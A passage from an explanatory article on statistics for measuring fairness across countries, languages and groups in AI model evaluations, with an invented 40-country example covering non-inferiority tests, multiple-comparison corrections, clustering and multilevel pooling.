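Averaged over the models, alignment was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with a gap of 0.0896. On a question with 11 options, that is about one step on the scale. The gap was larger than any found between groups defined by a single characteristic such as income, education or religion. Protestants and Muslims, for example, differed by about 0.05.

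Wightman and colleagues calculated an interval for each country from 5,000 bootstrap samples of the respondents. Their other results can be used to estimate the gap that chance would produce. The spread between countries and the share of the variation that country explains imply that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.06. With about 1,670 respondents per country, each country's mean has a standard error of roughly 0.0013. If 30 countries had the same true mean, chance would create an average gap of about 0.005 between the highest and lowest, only 6% of the measured gap. Subtracting the squared standard errors from the variance between countries would barely change it.

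Differences in who answered the survey do not explain Bulgaria's low score. When the researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had a similar mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, the differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation between countries fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

The intervals account only for the sampling of respondents, not for the choice of questions. On the 21 questions about personal values, such as how much someone resembles a described person, country mattered much less for most of the models. The questions about politics, climate and gay rights seem to account for much of the difference between countries, and a different set of questions could put another country last. The researchers also used only English prompts and a single wording.

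Two models can have nearly the same average but very different spreads across countries. On the questions that all ten models answered, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.703 and Mistral Large 0.708, but the standard deviation of country scores was 0.0315 for Claude and 0.0168 for Mistral. The smaller spread suggests that Mistral is fairer, but Mistral also tended to choose the middle of the scale, which can raise the lowest country's score without representing anybody's opinion well.

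### The worst of six groups of coffee drinkers

The order of the calculation also affects a worst-group score. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (October 2026) proposed a way to learn from people's preferences without sacrificing any group in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Standard preference training learns one policy for everyone, but their method can give different answers to users from different groups.

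They tested the idea on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six overlapping groups were everyone surveyed, people aged 45 and over, women, people with less knowledge of coffee, parents, and people working from home. For each group, they divided the average satisfaction from the best fixed mix of coffees by the satisfaction from the trained policy. This ratio, called distortion, is 1 if the policy does as well as that mix and higher if it does worse.

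The worst-group distortion was 1.08 for the new method and 1.28 for a standard method that learns one policy for everyone. An untrained policy, which served all four coffees equally often, scored 1.12. Training one policy for everyone raised average satisfaction but lowered it in several groups, so it did worse than the untrained policy on the worst-group measure.

Brodkey and colleagues got these figures by splitting the data into training and test sets in 100 ways and training each method 50 times on each split. They took the highest distortion among the six groups in each run, then averaged these maxima. The result is at least as high as the distortion of the group with the highest average distortion, and it can be higher because different groups can do worst in different runs. Each test set had only about 48 people aged 45 or over, so chance could easily produce an extreme value.

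Both methods share this bias, but it probably affects the new one more. Noise raises a maximum more when the groups are nearly equal than when one is clearly the worst. The measured reduction of 0.202, with a 95% interval from 0.151 to 0.253, may therefore understate the real improvement.

The researchers also limited the risk of choosing groups to fit the results. They selected the groups with the help of a tenth of the data and evaluated the methods on the rest, although they had explored the full dataset before splitting it. Besides reporting the worst-group score, they tested the difference between the two methods in each group, with Holm's correction for six tests. All six differences were significant, which is stronger evidence than a better worst-group score alone, because that score can improve while other groups get worse.

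### Do newer measures avoid the trap?

Several recent studies propose a single figure for inequality between languages. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, use the coefficient of variation, but first adjust for the difficulty of each test and language. They divide a model's score by the score that a typical model would get:

realisation ratio = actual score / expected score for that language and test.

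The coefficient of variation of these ratios measures how uneven the model's performance is. Haitian Creole appeared in only one of the 11 datasets, an easy one, so a plain average over models and tests ranked it among the ten best-served languages. After the adjustment corrected for this, it ranked 34th.

However, the method does not subtract sampling error, which can distort comparisons between models. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 50% in each of 40 countries, tested on 100 questions per country, would have a coefficient of variation of about 10% from chance alone. A model with a true accuracy of 90% in every country would have one of about 3.3%, so the weaker model would appear three times as uneven even though neither model's true accuracy varies by country.

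Hu and colleagues found that the older models mBERT and mT5-Base were less accurate than GPT-4 but more even. Noise doesn't explain this result, because it tends to make weaker models look less even. They also found that newer OpenAI models were both more accurate and more even than older ones. Noise could account for part of that trend, and how much depends on the size of the tests. Subtracting the mean squared standard error before taking the square root would remove the bias that noise adds to the variance.

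The realisation ratio also has a more basic limitation, which is that it hides failures shared by every model. If every model does badly in a language, the expected score is low, and a model that does equally badly gets a ratio of about 1. A model could therefore have a ratio of about 1 in every language and still be useless in several. The ratio measures whether a developer has neglected a language more than its competitors have, not whether the model works in that language.

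*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) divides the accuracy for each cultural group by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, then averages the ratios. This average was 0.972 when two models debated their answers and 0.964 for a larger single model, a difference that means little without an interval. The ratio also improves if a model gets worse for English speakers, so it should be reported with the accuracies. English-speaking countries had the highest accuracy, and dividing by the highest score can make equal groups look unequal. Among the 40 equal countries, dividing the average score by the highest would give about 0.88 instead of 1.

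*What Aggregate Accuracy Hides* introduces two measures for tests of emotional understanding. The Cultural Inequity Score measures how concentrated the disparities between languages are, and the Emotion-Stratified Gap compares languages for one emotion at a time. The study applied both to four models in six languages, using CEDAR, a question set from *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) that covers 14 emotions. One model built for many languages had a lower inequity score than a larger general model but was less accurate. All four models had their largest gap between languages for happiness, although their average accuracy on it was relatively high.

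Chance affects the second measure much more than the first. CEDAR has 1,166 text questions per language. If true accuracy were 60% in all six languages and errors were independent, the expected gap between the best and worst language would be 3.6 points. But if the questions are spread evenly over the 14 emotions, each emotion has about 83 per language, and the expected gap for a single emotion would be 14 points. The largest gap for any emotion would average about 22 points, even with no real differences between languages.

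A large gap for happiness in one model would therefore prove little. Finding the largest gap for the same emotion in all four models is better evidence. If the models' results were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 2,700 tries. The true probability is higher because the models answered the same questions. But accuracy on happiness is high, which reduces sampling noise and makes happiness unlikely to have the largest gap by chance.

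## A worked example: testing a claim about forty countries

Suppose that a developer announces a tuning method that "reduces cultural bias in 40 countries". The case is invented, and so are all its numbers. Writers in each country have produced 500 questions about everyday life there, and the developer counts higher accuracy on them as less bias. The model answers every question once before tuning and once after it. In each country, a fifth of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so a country's change in accuracy has a standard error of about √(0.2 / 500) = 0.02, or 2 points. These are the measured changes:

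| Change in accuracy (points) | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| +6 | 3 |
| +5 | 4 |
| +4 | 7 |
| +3 | 8 |
| +2 | 6 |
| +1 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 |
| −4 | 1 (country C) |
| −5 | 1 (country B) |
| −9 | 1 (country A) |

The mean change is +2.2 points. Whether the announcement is true depends on what it means.

### Three claims and their tests

The developer may mean only that the average improved, which a single test is enough to show. The standard error of the mean is 2 / √40 = 0.32 points, and the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 2.8, so the average clearly rose in these 40 countries. If the developer treats them as a sample of all countries, the real differences between countries add uncertainty, and the interval widens to 1.3–3.1.

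A critic may answer that the model got worse in countries A, B and C. One-sided tests, which look only for declines, give p-values of 0.000003, 0.006 and 0.023. All three are below 0.05, but the critic picked these countries out of 40 because their scores had fallen, so the correction must cover all 40 tests. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125, and only A's decline meets it. If the critic had named A, B and C before seeing these results, based on an earlier study, the family would contain only three tests, and all three declines would be significant under Holm's method.

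The developer may then make a weaker claim, that no country lost more than 5 points. Testing this requires a non-inferiority test, which assumes that a country has lost at least 5 points (the non-inferiority margin) unless the data rule that out. A country passes if its measured change minus 1.645 standard errors is above −5, which here means a change of −1.7 or better. Thirty-seven countries pass but A, B and C do not, so the developer cannot make the claim. B and C may have lost more than 5 points, but failing the test doesn't prove that they did.

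This claim also involves 40 tests, but it needs no correction. If one country really did lose 5 points or more, the developer will wrongly declare the method harmless only if all 40 countries pass, and that country has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. Requiring the other 39 to pass as well can only make a false declaration less likely. Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle, and it holds however the tests depend on each other. The critic's risks do add up, because a false alarm in any one of the 40 countries is enough to make an accusation wrong.

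Many readers would take the announcement to mean that bias fell in every country. The same principle applies to that claim, with the margin set to zero. To support it, each country would need a measured gain of at least 3.3 points, and only 14 of the forty have one.

### Thirteen questions or 1,740

The number of questions that each country needs follows from

n = (z_α + z_β)² × (d − Δ²) / δ²,

where d is the share of answers that change, Δ is the true change in accuracy, and δ is the distance between the true change and the value that the test has to rule out. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.84. To detect a true decline of 5 points from zero, a tester needs

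(1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.2 − 0.0025) / 0.05² ≈ 490,

or about 500 questions. Miller gives a more general formula for two-sided tests, which would require about 620.

The Bonferroni correction for 40 countries raises z_α to 3.02 and the number of questions needed to about 1,200. With only 500 questions, the corrected test would detect a true decline of 5 points about 30% of the time.

Showing that no country lost more than 5 points is harder still. Suppose that tuning changed accuracy in none of the 40 countries. With 500 questions, each country has an 80% chance of passing, but if their results are independent, the chance that all 40 pass is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. For a 95% chance that all of them pass, each must pass with a probability of 0.95^(1/40), or 99.87%. That makes z_β 3.02, and

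n = (1.645 + 3.02)² × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 1,740.

| Claim | True situation | Chance of confirming it | Questions per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average rose | +5 points everywhere | 80% | 13 |
| One country, named in advance, declined | −5 points there | 80% | 500 |
| One country, picked from 40, declined | −5 points there | 80% | 1,200 |
| No country lost more than 5 points | No change anywhere | 95% | 1,740 |

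The last figure depends heavily on how good the method is. If the method truly raised accuracy by 3 points in every country, every country would be 8 points from the margin, so about 680 questions per country would be enough. If it lowered accuracy by 2 points everywhere, the developer would need about 4,800 per country.

Non-inferiority testing also removes the reward for testing too little. A small sample makes a real harm "not significant" in an ordinary test, as happened with the Chinese groups that Qwen was meant to help, but it makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass. A country with 100 questions would need a measured gain of 2.4 points to rule out a loss of 5.

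### Choosing the groups and the margin beforehand

The developer should write down the countries, the margin and the thresholds before seeing any results. The margin depends on how large a loss would matter to the people who use the model, so it can't be derived from statistics.

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) used a preset margin in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* to test their own company's product, which helps US health insurers check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. The researchers compared the product's recommendations with those of nurses in 7,166 cases and decided in advance to accept a difference of up to 5 percentage points in error rates between two groups. If the 95% interval for the difference fell entirely within that margin, they would conclude that there was no meaningful difference.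 If it crossed the margin's edge, they would treat the result as inconclusive.

The interval for the difference between women and men ran from −1.7 to 0.7 points. The intervals for age and socioeconomic status were also inside the band. Race was recorded in only 920 cases. Its interval, from −4.8 to 3.7, was inside the band too, but after adjustment for the type of treatment and one other characteristic, it extended outside the band in all three versions of the analysis, running from −4.7 to 5.5 in one of them. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore called the result for race inconclusive, which is more careful than reporting "no significant difference".

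Their margin is generous, however. The system disagreed with the nurses in about 6% of cases, so one group's error rate could be almost twice another's and still be within 5 points of it. The result for race also depends on the conventional choice of interval. An equivalence test at the 5% level normally uses a 90% interval, which leaves 5% at each end, and 90% intervals would probably have fitted just inside the band in all three versions. The comparison was also between white patients and everyone else, so the average could have hidden a high error rate for one minority.

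Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn in *meval* that choosing groups to test after looking at their scores means forming a hypothesis once the results are known. Fixing the groups in advance prevents this, but a preset list can miss the group with the problem. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a program that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded characteristics, such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray. When an algorithm sorted the images into 15 groups by similarity, accuracy in the worst group was 0.61.

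Part of that gap arose because the algorithm could use the program's own predictions to form the groups. The worst group consisted mostly of images that the program had marked as enlarged hearts, so the program's false alarms were concentrated there. Still, a developer who tests 40 countries could use a similar search to look for a neglected dialect or region within one of them, and then confirm any finding on new questions.

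### Pairing answers and allowing for clusters

The standard error of 2 points assumes that the model answered the same questions before and after tuning. If the second test used new questions and accuracy was about 70%, the standard error would be 2.9 points, and detecting a 5-point decline would take about 1,040 questions instead of 500.

Some answers change only because the model's output is random. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, but it is a poor substitute because it forces every uncertain answer to be fully right or fully wrong. In another of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variance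 that repeated answers cannot remove.

Questions that belong together need a further adjustment. If five questions are about the same wedding custom, a model that has learned something wrong about it may fail all five. The variance of the mean then grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of questions per cluster and r is the correlation between two changes in the same cluster. With 100 clusters of five questions and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, and a country needs 700 questions instead of 500. The effect can be much larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that ignores the clusters.

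Ignoring clusters can also change a conclusion. Herlihy and colleagues analysed the errors of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 recordings from 105 people. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect beyond their separate effects (p below 0.001). When they used one average per speaker, the separate effects remained significant, but the evidence for the combined effect disappeared.

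When a question is translated for use in several countries, its results form a cluster across those countries. This makes the average less certain but does not invalidate the Bonferroni correction or the non-inferiority tests. If two countries' changes on the same question had a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error of the mean would rise from 0.32 to 0.70 points, and the interval for the average gain would run from 0.8 to 3.6 points.

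### Do the 40 countries really differ?

Before discussing particular countries, the developer should check whether the changes differ by more than chance would explain. Cochran's Q does this with one test:

Q = sum over all countries of (change − mean change)² / standard error².

If the standard errors differ, the mean must give more weight to countries with more precise results. If every country had the same true change, Q would average 39, one less than the number of countries, and would exceed 54.6 only 5% of the time. Here Q is 350.4 / 4 = 87.6, which has a p-value of about 0.00002. The method almost certainly affected some countries differently from others. The variance of the 40 changes is 9.0, and sampling noise accounts for 4.0 of it, so the true changes have a standard deviation of about √5.0 = 2.2 points.

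A non-significant Q would not have shown that the countries were equal. Herlihy and colleagues used a related test on 32 groups of diabetes patients and found no detectable differences in how often a program overlooked people who needed care. Because the intervals were so wide, the researchers concluded that the samples were too small, not that the program served all groups equally. Q is also poor at detecting a single outlier among many groups. If one country lost 5 points and the other 39 gained 3, Q would be non-significant about half the time.

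Simultaneous confidence intervals show which countries stand out. An ordinary 95% interval here extends 3.9 points to either side of the estimate, and on average two of 40 such intervals will miss the true value. The Bonferroni method widens each interval to 6.5 points on either side, which gives at least a 95% chance that all 40 contain their true values.

| Country | Change | Ordinary 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
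|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three best | +6 | 2.1 to 9.9 | −0.5 to 12.5 |
| C | −4 | −7.9 to −0.1 | −10.5 to 2.5 |
| B | −5 | −8.9 to −1.1 | −11.5 to 1.5 |
| A | −9 | −12.9 to −5.1 | −15.5 to −2.5 |

The average gain is beyond doubt, but these intervals show a clear change in only one country, and it is a loss, so the developer can't name any country that certainly benefited.

A country can also fall behind the others without clear evidence that it got worse. B and C are 7.4 and 6.4 points below the average of the other 39 countries. Both gaps remain significant in one-sided tests after correction for 40 comparisons, but the two countries' declines from their own starting scores do not. The developer could confidently say that the method worked less well in B and C and may have harmed them.

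Standard software covers only part of this. According to Sutariya and Petersen, the widely used fairness packages AIF360 and fairlearn include no statistical tests. Their free toolbox for medical images, meval, compares each group with people outside it and applies Holm's correction. They designed it to measure differences between groups rather than changes over time, but it accepts any score that is an average over items. A developer could enter each question's change as its score to test whether one country changed more than the others.

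### When a country has only twenty questions

All the intervals so far rely on the normal approximation, which fails in small samples. If a model answers all 20 of a country's questions correctly, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which meval uses for accuracy, avoids this:

(p + z² / 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / 4n²)) / (1 + z² / n).

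With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20. For 19 out of 20, it runs from 76% to 99%, while the usual formula gives 85% to 105%.

Paired changes have the same problem, because the formula gives an interval of zero width if none of the 20 answers changes after tuning. But if each answer had a 13% chance of getting worse, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the 20 did, so the data cannot rule out a loss of 13 points. Even if no answer gets worse, ruling out a loss of more than 5 points takes 59 questions per country, because 0.95^59 is the first power of 0.95 below 0.05.

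To test for any decline in a small sample, the tester can apply the sign test described above to the answers that changed. To meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00125, at least ten answers must have changed, and if only ten did, all of them must have got worse (0.5^10 = 0.00098). If a fifth of answers change on average, a country with 30 questions will have ten or more changes only about 6% of the time.

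The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem. Herlihy and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals calculated separately for each patient group contained the true value much less often than they should. Intervals performed well when they used one variance estimate for all groups, adjusted for each group's size. In the example, this would mean estimating the share of changed answers from all 40 countries together. The interval would be too narrow for a country where tuning had made the answers unusually unstable.

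### What pooling does to country A

Partial pooling shares information about the changes themselves. It applies the shrinkage described in the previous section through a multilevel (or hierarchical) model. The model assumes that the true changes in the 40 countries come from one bell curve. In the example, the model shrinks each country's estimated change to 5.0 / (5.0 + 4.0), or 56%, of its original distance from the mean.

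| Country | Measured change | Pooled estimate | Pooled 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three best | +6 | +4.3 | 1.4 to 7.2 |
| C | −4 | −1.2 | −4.2 to 1.7 |
| B | −5 | −1.8 | −4.7 to 1.1 |
| A | −9 | −4.0 | −6.9 to −1.1 |

The pooled intervals exclude zero for all 14 countries that gained 4 points or more, while the simultaneous intervals could not confirm a gain in any of them. Pooling helps here because most countries improved, which makes each measured improvement more credible.

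The drawback is that pooling shrinks country A's estimated loss from 9 points to 4, which is inside the margin. If A truly lost 9 points, the pooled interval does not contain that value. Pooling moves a country's estimate more when the country has less data. If A had only 100 questions, its pooled estimate would be almost exactly zero, and the report would not show the measured loss of 9 points.

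The underlying assumption, which statisticians call exchangeability, is that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger or smaller change in any particular country. This is often false for languages, because models have far more text in some than in others. *DEPART* (2026) used a multilevel model to separate the effects of language, model and test on multilingual scores. In every language model it covered, average scores differed step by step between classes of languages grouped by how much data they have. A multilevel model can allow for this by moving each country's estimate towards those of countries with similar amounts of data instead of towards the overall mean. But that does not help with a country that is unusual for a reason the analyst did not think to include.

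Herlihy and colleagues tested the intervals from their regression method, which also shares information between groups, on 32 groups of patients. The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than standard ones. However, the researchers averaged this success rate over all the groups. If the intervals for 31 groups contained the true value 98% of the time and the interval for the last group never did, the average would still be about 95%. A good average therefore can't show that the method is safe for an outlier. In the speech-recognition data, the method moved the estimate for Black men, the group with the most errors, towards the mean.

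Pooled estimates are especially unsuitable for testing the claim that no country lost more than 5 points. Suppose one country truly lost 5 points and the other 39 each gained 3. The separate non-inferiority test would wrongly pass that country 5% of the time, while a test based on the pooled interval would pass it more than 90% of the time.

Drug researchers have measured this problem in simulated trials that give one treatment to patients with different cancers. In *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) simulated five groups of 13 patients and set each method to wrongly declare the drug effective in 10% of cases when it worked in no group. When the drug worked in one group, a standard multilevel model's error rate for the others rose to about 17%. When it worked in two to four groups, the rate rose to between 21.6%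 and 42.1%, because the successes pulled up the estimates for groups where the drug did nothing.

Other models can estimate outliers separately. One gives each group a 50% prior probability of belonging to the common curve and 50% of being unrelated to the others. In the simulation with four successes, its error rate was 16.1%. A stricter version by Daniells and colleagues, which excludes clearly different groups from pooling, had a rate of 11.2%. In the invented case, such a model would probably leave A's estimate close to −9, because A is more than five standard errors below the average of the other countries.

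### Can a multilevel model replace the corrections?

Some statisticians would skip the corrections altogether. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) argues that the usual corrections guard against the wrong mistake. They limit the risk of finding an effect where the true effect is exactly zero, but a programme's effect on people is hardly ever exactly zero. Getting the direction of an effect wrong, or badly misjudging its size, matters more. A Bonferroni correction only widens the intervals around the same noisy estimates, while a multilevel model improves the estimates.

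Pooling also makes differences between groups less likely to look significant. For two groups with equally precise results, it multiplies the usual test statistic by

1 / √(1 + standard error² / true variance between groups).

In the example this factor is 0.75. It would be close to zero if the countries hardly differed, and false findings would almost disappear. If the countries differed greatly, it would be close to 1, and the analysis would lose little power. The Bonferroni correction applies the same penalty in both cases.

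Gelman and colleagues illustrated this with a study of coaching for a US college admissions test in eight schools. They simulated it 1,000 times with small true differences between the schools. Uncorrected comparisons produced at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of all the significant differences were in the right direction. With the multilevel model, only 5% of the simulations produced significant differences, and 89% of them were in the right direction. They also compared average mathematics scores across US states, where the true differences are large, and found more reliable differences with the multilevel model than with a false-discovery correction.

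The simulation is weaker evidence than it seems. It compares the multilevel model only with making no correction, and a Bonferroni correction would also have kept false alarms rare. The researchers drew the true effects from a bell curve, as the model assumes, so the simulation contained no country like country A. They also accept that a correction may be reasonable when true effects are close to zero. Their example is a study that reported more daughters among attractive parents, although its data allowed about 20 such comparisons.

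A Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior probabilities, does not automatically limit false findings either. *Flexible Bayesian Multiple Comparison Adjustment Using Dirichlet Process and Beta-Binomial Model Priors* (2022) shows that when all groups are equal, an analyst must adjust those prior probabilities to keep false findings down, which is another form of correction for multiple tests.

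Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, argue that only the Bayesian approach provides a way to decide which tests belong in a correction. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, reply that in either approach the choice of tests depends on the purpose of the analysis. They favour multilevel models but note that these models do not determine how harmful each kind of error is. In their view, Bonferroni suits only cases where real effects are rare and false alarms do far more harm than missed effects. They also warn that making no formal adjustment is very misleading in a broad search for possible effects.

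For the forty countries, the consequences of each kind of error matter most. A false alarm about country B means another round of testing for the developer, while a missed decline leaves everyone there with a worse model. Multilevel models are the best choice for estimating the average gain, the spread between countries and the likely size of each gain. Separate tests are better for promising that no country suffered a serious loss, because their error rate does not depend on what happened in other countries. Pooling did better when Daniells and colleagues varied the true effects at random, with the standard multilevel model reaching the right conclusion about all five groups in 63% of trials, compared with 58% for separate analyses. A developer who only wants as many correct conclusions as possible should pool, even though more of the wrong ones will be false findings of success.

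Analysts can also use the data to help choose between separate and pooled models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted both to its results for five laboratory tasks, using brms, a free package for the statistics language R. It kept the pooled model because that model better predicted data left out of the fitting. This check has the same weakness as average coverage, since one badly predicted country among 40 barely affects the total.

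Medical regulators may accept a Bayesian adjustment for multiple tests if the researchers specify it beforehand and show that its error rates are adequate, according to *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*. A developer could meet the same standard by simulating the planned analysis before testing the model. The simulations should include a case where 39 countries gain and one loses heavily, and the developer should report how often the analysis detects the loss.
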